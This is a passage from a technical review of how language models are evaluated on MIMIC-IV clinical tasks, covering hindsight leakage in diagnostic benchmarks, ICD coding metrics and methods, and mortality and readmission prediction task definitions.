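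Summaries can lose even more. *From Token to Token Pair* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested an automatic summariser that removed about 99% of the tokens from the first 24 hours of MIMIC-IV stays. With the summaries, the phenotyping F1 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, fell from 0.201 to 0.073. The even smaller Llama3-1B improved from 0.050 to 0.078, apparently because it followed the answer format far more often when the input was short. Merging common pairs of tokens into one, which loses no information, shortened the text by about 30% without lowering either model's score. Current large models can read far longer inputs, so they should need less shortening, but many published MIMIC-IV scores come from models that needed it.

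### HINDAUDIT's three channels for hindsight

Some benchmarks test a model as an agent, which reads a short case, orders tests and then names a diagnosis. Their makers usually write the case from the discharge summary. If the agent orders a test that the real patient never had, a simulator, often another language model, makes up a result. Zhu and colleagues identified three channels through which the final diagnosis could reach the agent:

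- **The diagnosis itself**, which many simulators receive as part of their input.
- **The patient's history from the discharge summary**, which the simulator also reads.
- **The case text** that the agent reads.

Benchmark makers have worried most about leakage from the simulator. The HINDAUDIT team trained classifiers to name the diagnosis from real laboratory results, and then gave them simulated ones. If the simulator were leaking the diagnosis, its results should point to it more clearly than real results do, but they pointed to it less clearly. Telling the simulator the diagnosis raised the classifiers' accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. Five tests for simulator leakage, each with a pass rule the team recorded in advance, were all negative.

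One possible exception was a group of 175 cases of illnesses that doctors usually recognise from blood and urine tests, such as kidney failure. In these cases, a 32-billion-parameter agent named the right diagnosis 4.0 percentage points more often when the simulator had the full file than when it had only the patient's sex and main complaint. The finding is tentative because the team chose this group after the main tests. It may still matter for newer agents, because the agents in the main tests hardly used their laboratory results.

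The case text had a much larger effect. The team prepared several versions of the same admissions and asked four models (three sizes of Qwen2.5 and Microsoft's Phi-4) to choose the diagnosis from the 50 groups. One version was a summary in the style of DiagGym, a simulated environment for diagnostic agents. A language model wrote it from the discharge record, with instructions to include only what happened before the patient came to the hospital, and a filter rejected any summary that stated the diagnosis. Another was the unedited history section of the discharge summary. The third reconstructed what was known when the patient arrived, using the triage record and the patient's sex, allergies, past illnesses and family history.

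| Text | Accuracy, 1,053 cases | Diagnosis names deleted | Replication, 1,091 cases | Six agents, 1,053 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge history | 45.3% | 41.7% | 43.1% | 43.2% |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7% | 36.1% | 36.2% | 37.9% |
| Presentation-time reconstruction | 25.4% | 21.4% | 25.0% | 30.7% |
| Sex and main complaint only | 25.2% | 20.1% | 23.5% | Not tested |

The best and worst of the four models scored 4.4 points apart when given the summaries. Switching from the reconstruction to the summary raised scores by 14.2 points on average, more than three times that gap.

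The team found this gap while exploring the data, after its planned tests of the simulators had come out negative. Exploratory findings often fail to hold up, so the team then registered a replication on patients whose cases no language model had yet diagnosed. It required both gaps to be statistically clear and at least 5 points wide. The gaps were 11.1 points for the summary and 18.1 for the discharge history. The new patients came from the same hospital and selection process, so the figures might differ at another hospital.

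Deleting the names of diagnoses from every version lowered all the scores by about 3 to 5 points but left the gap unchanged. Replacing the names with a placeholder raised the accuracy of a simple word-based classifier from 49.1% to 52.5%, probably because the number and position of the placeholders were clues. Writing style explains little of the gap, since rewriting the reconstruction as a narrative added only 1.5 points. The prompt mattered more, and different wording reduced the summary's advantage for one model from 14.9 to 10.0 points.

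Six agents that could order real test results also did better with the benchmark-style text, by 7.2 points on average. The gap was smaller than in the zero-shot test, perhaps because the agents could make up for missing details by ordering scans and examinations. Only Phi-4 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model swapped places in the ranking, and their scores were close in both versions. A benchmark with this flaw can therefore still be useful for choosing between models of clearly different strength, even though its scores overstate accuracy at the bedside. All the models tested were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, well behind the current best, and a stronger model might gain more or less from the same clues.

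### Why the gap is an upper bound

The reconstruction contains less than a doctor would know a few minutes after meeting the patient, because MIMIC-IV has no arrival note to describe how the illness began. Some of the 14.2 points must come from history that anyone could have obtained by asking.

For example, a history of the bile duct patient written after discharge might mention yellow eyes, dark urine and an ERCP, a procedure to examine and clear the bile duct. In HINDAUDIT's word-based classifier, "jaundice" and "ERCP" were among the strongest signs of bile duct or gallbladder disease. A doctor could have seen the yellow eyes at 13:05, but an ERCP during this stay would be known only in hindsight. The dark urine is harder to classify because the patient may have mentioned it on arrival, or a doctor may have asked about it only after seeing the ultrasound, and the finished text looks the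 same either way.

The choice of details complicates this further. Even if every detail in a summary was available on arrival, its author knew which ones had turned out to matter and could leave out the rest. The patient might also have mentioned a sore knee, a recent trip and a change of blood-pressure tablets.

The reconstruction may itself contain some hindsight, because its list of past illnesses comes from the discharge summary. This would make the measured gap too small. The effect is probably minor, because the reconstruction scored only 0.2 points higher than the patient's sex and main complaint alone. To learn how much of the gap is due to hindsight, researchers would need notes written on arrival, which means using another hospital's data. Until then, Zhu and colleagues recommend building cases from information recorded on arrival, or at least reporting a score on such cases next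 to the main one.

### One patient at three points

The same invented patient can supply several test cases, depending on the cut-off.

| Cut-off | What the model may read | Fair questions | Questions that come too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, 14 March, 13:05 | Age, sex, "abdominal pain, fever", vital signs, pain score, urgency level, records of earlier admissions | What are the likely causes? Which tests should come first? Will he need intensive care within 24 hours? Will he die in hospital? | None of these |
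| 24 hours, 15 March, 13:05 | Also the high lactate and bilirubin, the ultrasound report, the antibiotic, the move to intensive care and the drug infusion | Will he die in hospital? How much longer will he stay? What will the blood culture grow? | Will he need intensive care? |
| After discharge, once the summary is signed on 23 March | The whole stay and the discharge summary | Which ICD codes apply? What should a short account of the stay include? | What is the diagnosis? Will he die in hospital? How long will he stay? |

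It is fair to ask a model for the diagnosis at triage, but harsh to accept only one answer. Fever and abdominal pain fit a bile duct infection, but they also fit a kidney infection, appendicitis and many other conditions. A model that lists bile duct infection among several possibilities and recommends liver tests and an ultrasound has done about as well as anyone could with that record. Marking it wrong because its first guess was a kidney infection would understate its ability.

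With a cut-off at 24 hours, the input includes an ultrasound showing a widened bile duct and an antibiotic that suggests the doctors already suspect an infection. A model that gives the correct diagnosis may be interpreting the evidence or merely following the doctors. To test interpretation, a benchmark maker could set the cut-off just after the ultrasound report at 16:00 and remove the treatments from the input. For predicting death, the treatments can stay because the doctors know about them too, but part of the model's accuracy will then come from the doctors' judgement of how ill the patient is.

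The 24-hour case also shows the problem with the 48-hour inclusion rule. This man qualifies because he stayed in intensive care until 17 March. If he had died there on the morning of 16 March, the benchmark would have excluded him, even though his record at the cut-off would have been the same.

Coding after discharge is a fair test even when the model is given the full summary, because human coders read the same signed notes. The natural time to predict readmission within 30 days is when the patient goes home, at 14:00 on 21 March, while staff can still arrange a follow-up visit. But his doctor signs the summary two days later, so a model that needs it could predict readmission only after he had left.

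## Testing medical coding from discharge summaries

A coding benchmark gives a model the discharge summary and asks for the ICD codes that the hospital's coders assigned to the stay. The model can fairly use information from the whole stay because coders also work after discharge. The task is hard mainly because ICD-10-CM, the American version of the classification, has more than 70,000 diagnosis codes. Most stays need only a small number of them. Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, counted about 16 codes per note in a sample of 150 MIMIC-IV notes.

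Coding is a different skill from diagnosis. A coder looks up each documented condition in an alphabetical index, checks the code in a structured list and applies official guidelines, such as those on which codes go together. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding* that coders may not draw medical conclusions of their own. If a blood test points to kidney failure but no doctor wrote the diagnosis down, the coder has to leave it out. Under a less intuitive rule, an inpatient discharged from an American hospital with "probable" pneumonia gets the same code as one with confirmed pneumonia.

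The codes also affect the hospital's income. *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2025) explains that the codes place each stay in a payment group with its own rate, and that the main diagnosis usually matters most.

### Scoring one note by hand

*Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Eng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MIMIC-IV. A patient had pain in the lower right abdomen, and a scan showed inflammation of the appendix and the nearby bowel. The doctors' final diagnosis was colitis "vs." appendicitis. The hospital's coders assigned a code for each, K52.9 and K35.80. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave both codes and added G47.33, for the sleep apnoea in the patient's medical history.

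Two of the model's three codes match and none is missing, so precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and both F1 and micro-F1 are 0.80. Macro-F1 is 0.67, the average of 1 for each of the two correct codes and 0 for the sleep apnoea code.

The gap can be much wider in a larger test set, because a few common codes make up much of the total. Suppose 50 of 100 notes have the code for high blood pressure, and a model assigns it correctly to 45 of them and wrongly to five other notes. The model also misses all ten rare codes, which occur once each.

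| | Correct | Wrongly added | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 45 | 5 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Each of the ten rare codes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All codes pooled (micro-F1) | 45 | 5 | 15 | 0.82 |
| Average over the 11 codes (macro-F1) | | | | 0.08 |

Both figures are correct. The first is closer to the share of coding work the model gets right, and the second shows that it can handle only one of the 11 codes.

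### The standard test sets

Edin, Junge and colleagues (2023) reproduced the leading coding models in *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* and found that several had scored too low because of weak configurations and poorly sampled training and test splits. Their own splits drop every code with fewer than ten training examples and distribute the rest so that every code tested also appears in the training data.

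Removing rare codes makes scores more stable, since a model's result on a code that appears once in the test set is largely luck. But it removes some of the hardest cases. In the MIMIC-IV data used in *CoLa-ICD* (Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman, 2026), 19,532 of 25,945 codes (75%) had at most ten training examples. The "full-code" version of the benchmark keeps only the codes that remain after this filtering, so it covers thousands of codes but far fewer than 70,000.

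Leaving out the rare codes affects macro-F1 far more than micro-F1. PLM-ICD, the best model in Edin and colleagues' comparison, had a micro-F1 of 0.567 and a macro-F1 of 0.049 when Cheng and colleagues tested it with the rare codes included. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.596 and 0.237 on the splits without them. Some of the nearly fivefold difference in macro-F1 may come from the formula. Edin and colleagues found that earlier papers had calculated macro-F1 poorly, and correcting this doubled the score. Macro-F1 scores are therefore hard to compare across papers.

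A 50-code version keeps only the 50 most common codes and drops notes that have none of them. It is popular because it is small and easy to run. Of 25 coding studies that Gan and colleagues looked at, eight reported only 50-code results. Yet in MIMIC-III, the 50 most common codes make up only 34% of all the codes assigned, and no stay has all its codes among them. Even the 800 most common codes fully cover only about 20% of stays.

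Models can also rank differently on the 50-code version than on the full set. In one comparison that Gan and colleagues cite, a plain neural network beat a newer design on 50 codes but lost to it on the full set. A hospital needs all the codes, so someone choosing a model for it based on the 50-code results could pick the wrong one.

### How PLM-ICD assigns codes

PLM-ICD (2022) is an encoder classifier that had already learned from biomedical papers and clinical notes before its training on coding. It cuts a long discharge summary into segments and turns each token into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. Then, for every code on its list, it gives each token a weight. The word "appendix" should get a high weight for the appendicitis code and a low one for high blood pressure. The weighted average of the tokens is a summary of the note for that one code, and the model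 turns it into a probability. In symbols, for code *l* and tokens *t*₁, *t*₂, and so on:

> *h*ₗ = Σⱼ *a*ⱼₗ *t*ⱼ  and  *p*ₗ = σ(*z*ₗ · *h*ₗ)

*a*ⱼₗ is the weight of token *j* for code *l*, *z*ₗ is a list of numbers learned for that code, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. PLM-ICD assigns the code if the probability is above a threshold, which researchers usually choose to maximise micro-F1. A single threshold chosen this way suits common codes but may be too high for rare ones, which have few training examples and seldom receive high probabilities.

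With this design, PLM-ICD scores every code on its list for every note. It can't skip a code or output one that doesn't exist, but it also can't assign a valid code that is missing from the list.

### Training a language model to write codes

A generative language model has to write each code from memory, character by character. To test how well a model can learn this, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with four billion parameters, in stages on the splits from Edin and colleagues. The scores below are percentages.

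| Model on MIMIC-IV | 50 codes, micro-F1 | Full codes, micro-F1 | Full codes, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, zero-shot | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, best prompt | 11.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 73.0 | 52.0 | 20.0 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 73.6 | 58.6 | 20.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with hints | 73.4 | 58.7 | 21.2 |
| PLM-ICD | 73.5 | 59.6 | 23.7 |

The zero-shot score of 0.6 is a poor measure of the model's medical knowledge. Prompted models often wrote codes that do not exist or put codes outside the markers the scoring program checked, and these answers received no credit. The prompt also did not include a list of codes, so even in the 50-code version the model had no information about which 50 counted. In the full version, 18.9% of the few valid codes Qwen3-4B gave were correct, but the correct ones made up only 0.3% of the codes it should have found.

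In the first stage, fine-tuning, the model is given a discharge summary and the hospital's codes for it, and learns to predict the list of codes one token at a time. This teaches it the answer format, the codes themselves and how often this hospital uses each one. Fine-tuning raised micro-F1 from 0.6 to 52.0, by far the largest gain. But the training never scores the list as a whole, and how well the model predicts the next token only roughly measures how good its list is.

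Reinforcement learning does score the whole list. For each training note, the model writes eight answers, and a program calculates the F1 of each one against the hospital's codes. An answer without valid codes gets 0. Suppose that a note has four correct codes. An answer with three of them and one wrong code has an F1 of 0.75, and an answer with two right and two wrong has 0.50. The method, called GRPO, compares each answer with the other answers to the same note:

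> advantage = (F1 of the answer − average F1 of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

With an average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the two answers get +1.0 and −0.67. Training then makes answers like the first more likely and answers like the second less likely, while a penalty keeps the model from moving too far from an earlier version. On the full set of codes, recall rose from 46.8% to 54.2% and precision from 58.5% to 63.7%.

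Rare codes gained much less. Macro-F1 rose by only 0.6 points, and for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, it fell from 11.8 to 10.8. The reward probably explains this. A common code affects the F1 of thousands of answers and a rare one affects only a few, so the model learns mostly from the common ones.

The hints in the last stage were meant to fix this. Wang and colleagues ran the model on its training notes, recorded which codes it missed, and then repeated the reinforcement learning with some of those codes included in half of the prompts. They favoured codes that were rare or often missed, and gave no hints during testing. Macro-F1 was 0.6 points higher than with plain reinforcement learning and micro-F1 was 0.1 points higher, but these differences are small enough that chance could explain them.

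After training, the language model was still slightly behind PLM-ICD on the full set of codes. The reinforcement learning alone took about 160 hours on four high-end processors, whereas PLM-ICD was trained on one. For a hospital that only wants the most common codes filled in, the older PLM-ICD seems the better choice. However, Wang and colleagues trained only very small models, and larger ones may gain more from the same training.

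### Rare codes and injuries

An average score over all codes can hide where each kind of system fails. In September 2026, Eng and colleagues tested several systems on 150 MIMIC-IV notes, which they selected to include enough rare codes. They called a code rare if it had at most 100 training examples, uncommon if it had 101 to 1,000, and common if it had more. They also made a separate set of 153 notes about injuries.

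Injuries are a good test of whether a system can follow rules, because one event often needs several codes. If a woman breaks her wrist falling down the stairs at home, the coder records the fracture, the fall and the place where it happened. Many of these codes also need a seventh character, which can show whether this is the first treatment for the injury.

The researchers compared PLM-ICD with two ways of using Claude Opus 4.6. One was CodeSeeker, a fixed workflow in which the model analyses the note, finds possible codes, assigns some of them and checks the result. The other was an agent that could search the official index, browse related codes and read the guidelines in any order. It could submit only codes that its searches had returned, which prevented it from inventing any. The table shows micro-F1 within each group. The injury columns count only codes for injuries, poisonings and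 their external causes.

| System | Rare | Uncommon | Common | Injury, rare | Injury, uncommon | Injury, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | .227 | .471 | .656 | .256 | .375 | .435 |
| CodeSeeker with Opus 4.6 | .560 | .483 | .607 | .010 | .027 | .013 |
| Agent with Opus 4.6 | .354 | .425 | .577 | .276 | .363 | .280 |
| Opus 4.6 without the references | .182 | .285 | .498 | .142 | .249 | .050 |

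PLM-ICD's score falls by almost two-thirds from common to rare codes, as expected of a model that learns each code from examples. CodeSeeker can look codes up, so its score hardly depends on how common a code is at this hospital. Its score does vary with the language model it uses, and was only .341 on rare codes with OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

CodeSeeker failed almost completely on injuries. Eng and colleagues attribute this to the fixed order of its steps, since the need for a cause or place code may become clear only after the workflow has finished searching. This explains the missing cause and place codes well, but it is less convincing for the injury codes, which an ordinary search for "fracture" should find. A more specific flaw in CodeSeeker may have contributed, so the result is limited evidence against fixed workflows in general.

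The agent recovered much of the loss. Eng and colleagues write that PLM-ICD still outperformed it on injuries, but their table supports this clearly only for common codes, where PLM-ICD led by .155. PLM-ICD led by .012 on uncommon codes, and the agent led by .020 on rare codes. Both gaps are well within the margin of error.

The references helped most with codes that the rules require but the note does not suggest. Opus 4.6 found 24.1% of the common injury codes with the references and only 2.8% without them. Even so, when the agents missed a code for the cause or place of an injury, about 80% or more of the misses occurred because none of their searches had returned the code. A doctor may not record where a patient fell, so nothing in the note prompts the agent to search for that code.

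When the agents did find plausible codes, they had trouble choosing among them. Only 56% of the codes that Opus 4.6 submitted matched the hospital's, and the other models did worse. Checking codes against the official list didn't help much, since most of the wrong codes passed. They were real codes for something in the note, but the hospital's coders had not used them.

Giving the agent PLM-ICD's suggestions as a starting point helped GPT-5.2, which otherwise searched too little. But it made Opus 4.6 worse at rare codes, because the model focused on checking the suggestions and found fewer codes on its own.

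### The claim that language models are "poor medical coders"

*Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush et al., 2024) reports that models without fine-tuning often invented codes or failed to give the exact one. Scores were also low in later zero-shot tests, for example 0.19 to 0.35 in MedHELM and near zero for Qwen3-4B.

The newer studies suggest that the claim is true of models that must answer from memory, but much less so of models given training or a code book. After training, a small language model came within a point of PLM-ICD. Opus 4.6 roughly doubled its score on rare codes when it could look them up, and in CodeSeeker it did far better on rare codes than PLM-ICD. Human coders also use references, so a test without them probably understates how useful a model could be in a coding department.

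PLM-ICD may also score well largely because its training and test notes come from the same hospital. In *From Documents to Spans*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested coding systems on two expert-coded collections, using the full set of about 70,000 codes. MDACE comes from MIMIC-III, and ACI consists of notes from outpatient visits. PLM-ICD, trained mostly on MIMIC-IV, reached a micro-F1 of 54.8% on MDACE but only 21.0% on ACI, where just one in eight of its codes was correct. The CodeSeeker workflow, with GPT-5, scored 46.0% on MDACE and 57.2% on ACI. A language model with eight billion parameters did best on both, scoring 57.2% and 67.3%. Zhang and colleagues had trained it on 200,000 short phrases paired with codes and only 248 complete documents.

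Outpatient notes differ from discharge summaries in length and content, so PLM-ICD's drop is partly due to the type of note as well as the change of hospital. Still, the ranking on MIMIC-IV is a weak guide to which system would work best at a hospital outside Boston.

### Errors in the assigned codes

All the MIMIC-IV scores above measure agreement with the hospital's codes, but coders work quickly and sometimes make mistakes. These errors affect billing and also other benchmarks that use the same codes to label patients' conditions.

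One problem is missing codes. Searle and colleagues looked for them in MIMIC-III, which mostly predates the notes in the ICD-10 benchmarks and uses the older ICD-9 codes. They used a program to match terms from the list of diagnoses, which most discharge summaries contain, to the 400 most common codes, then compared the matches with the codes the hospital had assigned. Among the ten most common codes, the share that seemed to be missing ranged from 0% to 35%. The code for high blood pressure was missing from 3,312 stays in which the doctors had apparently listed the condition. Longer lists of diagnoses tended to have more missing codes, perhaps because coders were short of time.

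Some of these omissions may be correct, because a program that matches terms does not know all the coding rules, some of which replace a general code with a more specific one. For example, a patient with both high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease gets a combined code. Two people, one of them a qualified coder, checked a sample of the apparently missing codes and judged 88% of the matches to be right, but this mainly confirms that the condition was in the text. The 35% figure is best read as an upper estimate for the worst of the ten codes.

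The opposite problem is an assigned code that the discharge summary does not support. Coders can read the whole chart, including notes that MIMIC-IV does not release. Zhang and colleagues asked a language model, Llama 3.3, to find supporting text for each of about 1.8 million assigned codes, and it found none for 20.6% of them. They conclude that MIMIC-IV is unsuitable as a reliable benchmark. But a model can overlook evidence. In a study by Li and colleagues, medical professionals searched 150 notes and found support for 2,223 of 2,422 codes, leaving 8% without any. They accepted indirect evidence, such as a drug that implies a condition, so a stricter coder might have found support for fewer codes.

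These figures give a rough upper limit on the score. If 8% of the codes lack support, a model that assigned every supported code and no others would have a recall of about 0.92 and an F1 of about 0.96. If 20.6% lack support, its F1 would be about 0.89. Both F1 scores are far above PLM-ICD's 0.596, so missing documents explain only a small part of the shortfall. Missing codes lower the limit further, because a model loses precision when it correctly reports a diagnosis the coders missed.

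Finally, coders disagree with one another. The experts who produced MDACE coded MIMIC-III charts from scratch, and according to Li and colleagues, their codes overlapped with the hospital's by only 37% on average. Part of the difference arose because the experts worked in ICD-10 and their codes were then converted to ICD-9. The worked example shows a milder disagreement, over sleep apnoea. Eng and colleagues consider the code defensible, but the hospital's coders left it out, apparently because nobody treated the condition during the stay.

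Expert coding does not remove the problem entirely. In one ACI note, a woman sprained her wrist when she hit a pole while playing tennis. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained coded the sprain, the collision and the sport, as the guidelines allow. The experts had coded only the sprain, so the model's other two codes counted as errors.

Nobody has corrected the labels at scale, mainly because of the cost. Searle and colleagues estimated that having two coders recode all 52,726 admissions in MIMIC-III would take more than two years and cost about $316,000, not counting the work of a third coder to settle disagreements.

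### What coders need from a benchmark

Gan and colleagues reviewed coding research from medical coders' point of view and made eight recommendations, the first four of which concern scoring. They recommend that researchers prioritize results on the full set of codes over 50-code results, and report measures that do not depend on one threshold. They also recommend reporting AUPRC alongside AUROC, because PLM-ICD's AUROC is above 95% even though many of the codes it assigns are wrong. The fourth recommendation is to use the measures by which hospitals judge human coders.

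One of these is the exact match rate, the share of stays for which every code is right. It matters because a coder who has to correct even one code may need to reread the whole note, in which case the model has saved little time. None of the six models that Edin and colleagues reproduced got more than 1.1% of stays exactly right. In a British study of 50 stays, human coders got 54% exactly right.

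The exact match rate can be low even for an accurate model when notes have many codes. With 16 codes per note, a model that got each code right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get every code right in only 44% of notes. The other measure, the Jaccard score, gives partial credit by dividing the number of codes that two lists share by the number of distinct codes across both. In the worked example it is 2/3. PLM-ICD averaged 42% on MIMIC-IV, while the median accuracy of human coders in 32 British studies was 83%.

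That comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The British studies defined accuracy in different ways, and many did not require the full code to match. When Gan and colleagues compared only the first three characters of each code, PLM-ICD's score rose to 51%. MIMIC-IV's labels also contain errors that no model could predict from the notes. The 37% overlap between two sets of coders on MIMIC-III suggests that people would do worse on this benchmark than in the British studies. A fair comparison would score professional coders on the same discharge summaries against the same labels.

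The fifth recommendation is to automate only the stays that a model can code well and to leave the rest to people. A benchmark for this would have to test whether a model can identify those stays. It could, for instance, report the exact match rate for only the 20% of notes where the model's confidence is highest. A model with a mediocre average might do well on such a test, and a hospital could save some work by using that model.

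Gan and colleagues also argue for tools that help coders rather than replace them, such as programs that suggest codes, link each code to its evidence or check finished work for mistakes. Standard benchmarks are badly suited to testing programs that check for mistakes, because a model that reports high blood pressure the doctors listed but the coder forgot is marked wrong under micro-F1, even though an auditor would count that as a success.

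## Testing predictions of death, readmission and length of stay

Outcome prediction means predicting whether a patient will die, return to hospital soon after leaving or stay for a long time. The correct answers come from recorded dates and times, so they are less open to dispute than billing codes. Language models are usually compared with statistical models trained on the hospital's past patients, such as XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without fine-tuning did worse than such locally trained models, though the GPT models were improving with each release. Newer benchmarks give conflicting results on whether this still holds, partly because they define tasks with the same name differently.

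### What each task asks

An exact definition of a prediction task includes the outcome, the time of the prediction, the horizon (how far ahead the outcome may occur) and which patients are excluded. Few of these details appear in a task's name. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) use "in-hospital mortality" for three different tests in *ClinicRealm*. Keoliya, Choi and colleagues (2025) use the same name for a fourth test in their benchmark, CAREBench, described in *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*.

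| Test of "in-hospital mortality" | Outcome | Time of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Solaiman and colleagues | Death before discharge | One hour after arrival in the emergency department |
| REACT-LLM | Death before discharge | After 24 hours in intensive care |
| Uddin and colleagues | Death before discharge | After 48 hours in intensive care |
| ClinicRealm, admission notes from MIMIC-III | Death before discharge | After the first 24 hours in hospital |
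| ClinicRealm, MIMIC-IV | Death before discharge | At discharge, from the whole stay or the discharge summary |
| CAREBench | Death within 12 hours | During the intensive-care stay |

Changing only the predicted outcome can change a model's score by several points. Gupta and colleagues trained XGBoost on MIMIC-IV to predict two outcomes separately. Its AUROC was 0.817 for death in intensive care and 0.868 for death in hospital.

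If a woman leaves the hospital for a hospice and dies there three days later, every test in the table counts her as a survivor. A test of death within 90 days of discharge, such as the experiment on cancer patients discussed later, would count her as a death. ClinicRealm would also count her as readmitted, because its readmission label includes anyone who dies within 30 days of discharge. REACT-LLM would count her as not readmitted, because its label covers only new hospital admissions within 30 days. Gupta and colleagues have separate tasks for readmission to hospital and readmission to intensive care. All of these readmission tests count a patient who returns to a different hospital as not readmitted, because MIMIC-IV has no record of the visit.

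Definitions of the length-of-stay task vary just as much. Harutyunyan and colleagues predict the remaining time, hour by hour. REACT-LLM tests predictions of whether the whole hospital stay will exceed 14 days, although the wording in its prompt is "longer than average". ClinicRealm tests predictions of the remaining number of days, but only on 485 Covid-19 patients from a Chinese hospital. Deaths complicate all three versions, since a patient who dies on the third day has the same length of stay as one who recovers and goes home that day.

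### ClinicRealm's results on notes

ClinicRealm compares 15 generative language models, five encoders and 11 conventional models. The conventional models include XGBoost and several neural networks designed for health records, such as AdaCare. The table gives AUROCs for some of the leading models. The two MIMIC-IV scores for GatorTron, an encoder trained on clinical text, come from the project's web page, *Benchmark Results*.

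| Task | Input | Prompted language model | Model trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Admission notes (MIMIC-III) | DeepSeek-R1, 0.908 | GatorTron, 0.880 |
| Death | Discharge summary | DeepSeek-V3.1, 0.979 | GatorTron, 0.915 |
| Readmission | Discharge summary | o3-mini-high, 0.876 | GatorTron, 0.760 |
| Death | Daily measurements | GPT-4o with examples, 0.860 | AdaCare, 0.943 |
| Readmission | Daily measurements | GPT-5, 0.657 | LSTM, 0.825 |

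On notes, the prompted models lead in every row of results, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that they "decisively outperform" fine-tuned encoders. But the comparison favored the prompted models, which could read up to 8,192 tokens of each note, while the encoders could read only 512. This limit applied even to Clinical-Longformer, an encoder built for long documents. A discharge summary opens with the patient's complaint and history, so the encoders probably never received the part about how the stay ended.

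The summary was also written after the outcome, so the score of 0.979 doesn't measure forecasting, and Zhu and colleagues call the task document classification. They deleted words such as "expired" and "deceased", but a summary that describes a family meeting and a switch to comfort care still reveals the outcome. Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, scored 0.966 on the same summaries, according to *Benchmark Results*. A high score on this task is therefore weak evidence of clinical judgement.

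Predictions from the admission notes are real forecasts. DeepSeek-R1 led GatorTron by 2.8 points on them, even though GatorTron's original training text included notes from MIMIC-III. But only 20 of the 200 patients in the test set died, so each AUROC is uncertain by several points and the lead could easily be due to chance. The MIMIC-IV test set also has 200 patients, of whom 17 died.

Predicting readmission is also a forecast, but the score of 0.876 is surprisingly high for an outcome that depends so much on life at home. The labels may partly explain this, because all 200 test patients have one, including the 17 who died in hospital and could not return. If the rule that counts deaths as readmissions also covers these 17, they make up about a third of the 53 positive cases, and a model can recognise most of them from the summary.

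### ClinicRealm's results on structured data

ClinicRealm's structured tests use each day's last value for 17 measurements, such as blood pressure. The conventional models score higher than the language models when trained on the full set of 8,750 patients. In predicting death, AdaCare scored 0.943 and GPT-5 scored 0.813. The input runs until discharge, so a dying patient's last blood pressure may come from the final hours of life. AdaCare's score therefore reflects how well it recognises a patient who is already dying, and is weak evidence that it could give early warning.

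With only ten training patients, five of whom had the outcome, AdaCare fell to 0.800, below GPT-4o's 0.860. Zhu and colleagues call GPT-4o's result zero-shot, but the prompt included example cases, and without them GPT-4o scored 0.762. The comparison still matters for a new or rare disease, when a hospital may have only a handful of past cases. For predicting death in general, hospitals have thousands of cases, so outperforming a model trained on ten shows little.

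Combining the discharge summary with the measurements didn't help the prompted models. GPT-5 scored 0.976 for predicting death from the summary alone and 0.920 with both. The measurements seem to have interfered with its use of the summary, which already contained the answer.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their exact scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The problems with text length, labels and small test sets would affect a newer model's scores in the same way.

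### REACT-LLM's seven outcomes

REACT-LLM tests how well models predict seven outcomes from structured data, using 600 test patients from MIMIC-IV and 600 from MIMIC-III. It trains the conventional models on 6,600 patients with default settings and tests the language models zero-shot. The table shows the best AUROC for each kind of model on MIMIC-IV.

| Outcome | Patients with the outcome | Best conventional model | Best language model |
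|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 27.0% | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 14.6% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| More than one intensive-care stay | 22.0% | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Sepsis in intensive care | 62.4% | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Acute kidney injury in intensive care | 47.4% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Hospital stay over 14 days | 31.3% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Intensive care within 12 hours of admission | 65.3% | 0.76 | 0.59 |

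The conventional models score best in every row, but several rows do not test prediction. The input covers the first 24 hours in intensive care, so whether a patient entered intensive care within 12 hours of admission is already settled. In the prompt for kidney injury, the question is whether it will develop within those same 24 hours, so the laboratory values may already contain the evidence for the answer. The inputs also include procedure codes, such as one for 96 hours of mechanical ventilation. Nobody can know after 24 hours that a patient will need ventilation for that long, and the code probably helps to predict death and a long stay.

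The strangest results are for readmission, where five of the six language models in the MIMIC-IV comparison scored between 0.36 and 0.43, well below the 0.5 of random guessing. A model that scores this low must be consistently wrong about something. The most likely explanation is that REACT-LLM uses the same patients for all seven outcomes, so the readmission test includes the 27% who died in hospital. These patients could not return, and they are labelled "not readmitted". A language model that gives the sickest patients the highest risk of readmission therefore gets these cases wrong.

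The arithmetic fits this explanation. Patients without a readmission make up 85.4% of the sample, and those who died make up 27.0/85.4, or about 32%, of that group. Suppose that a model ranks every patient who died above every patient who returned, and otherwise guesses. Its AUROC would be

> 0.32 × 0 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.34

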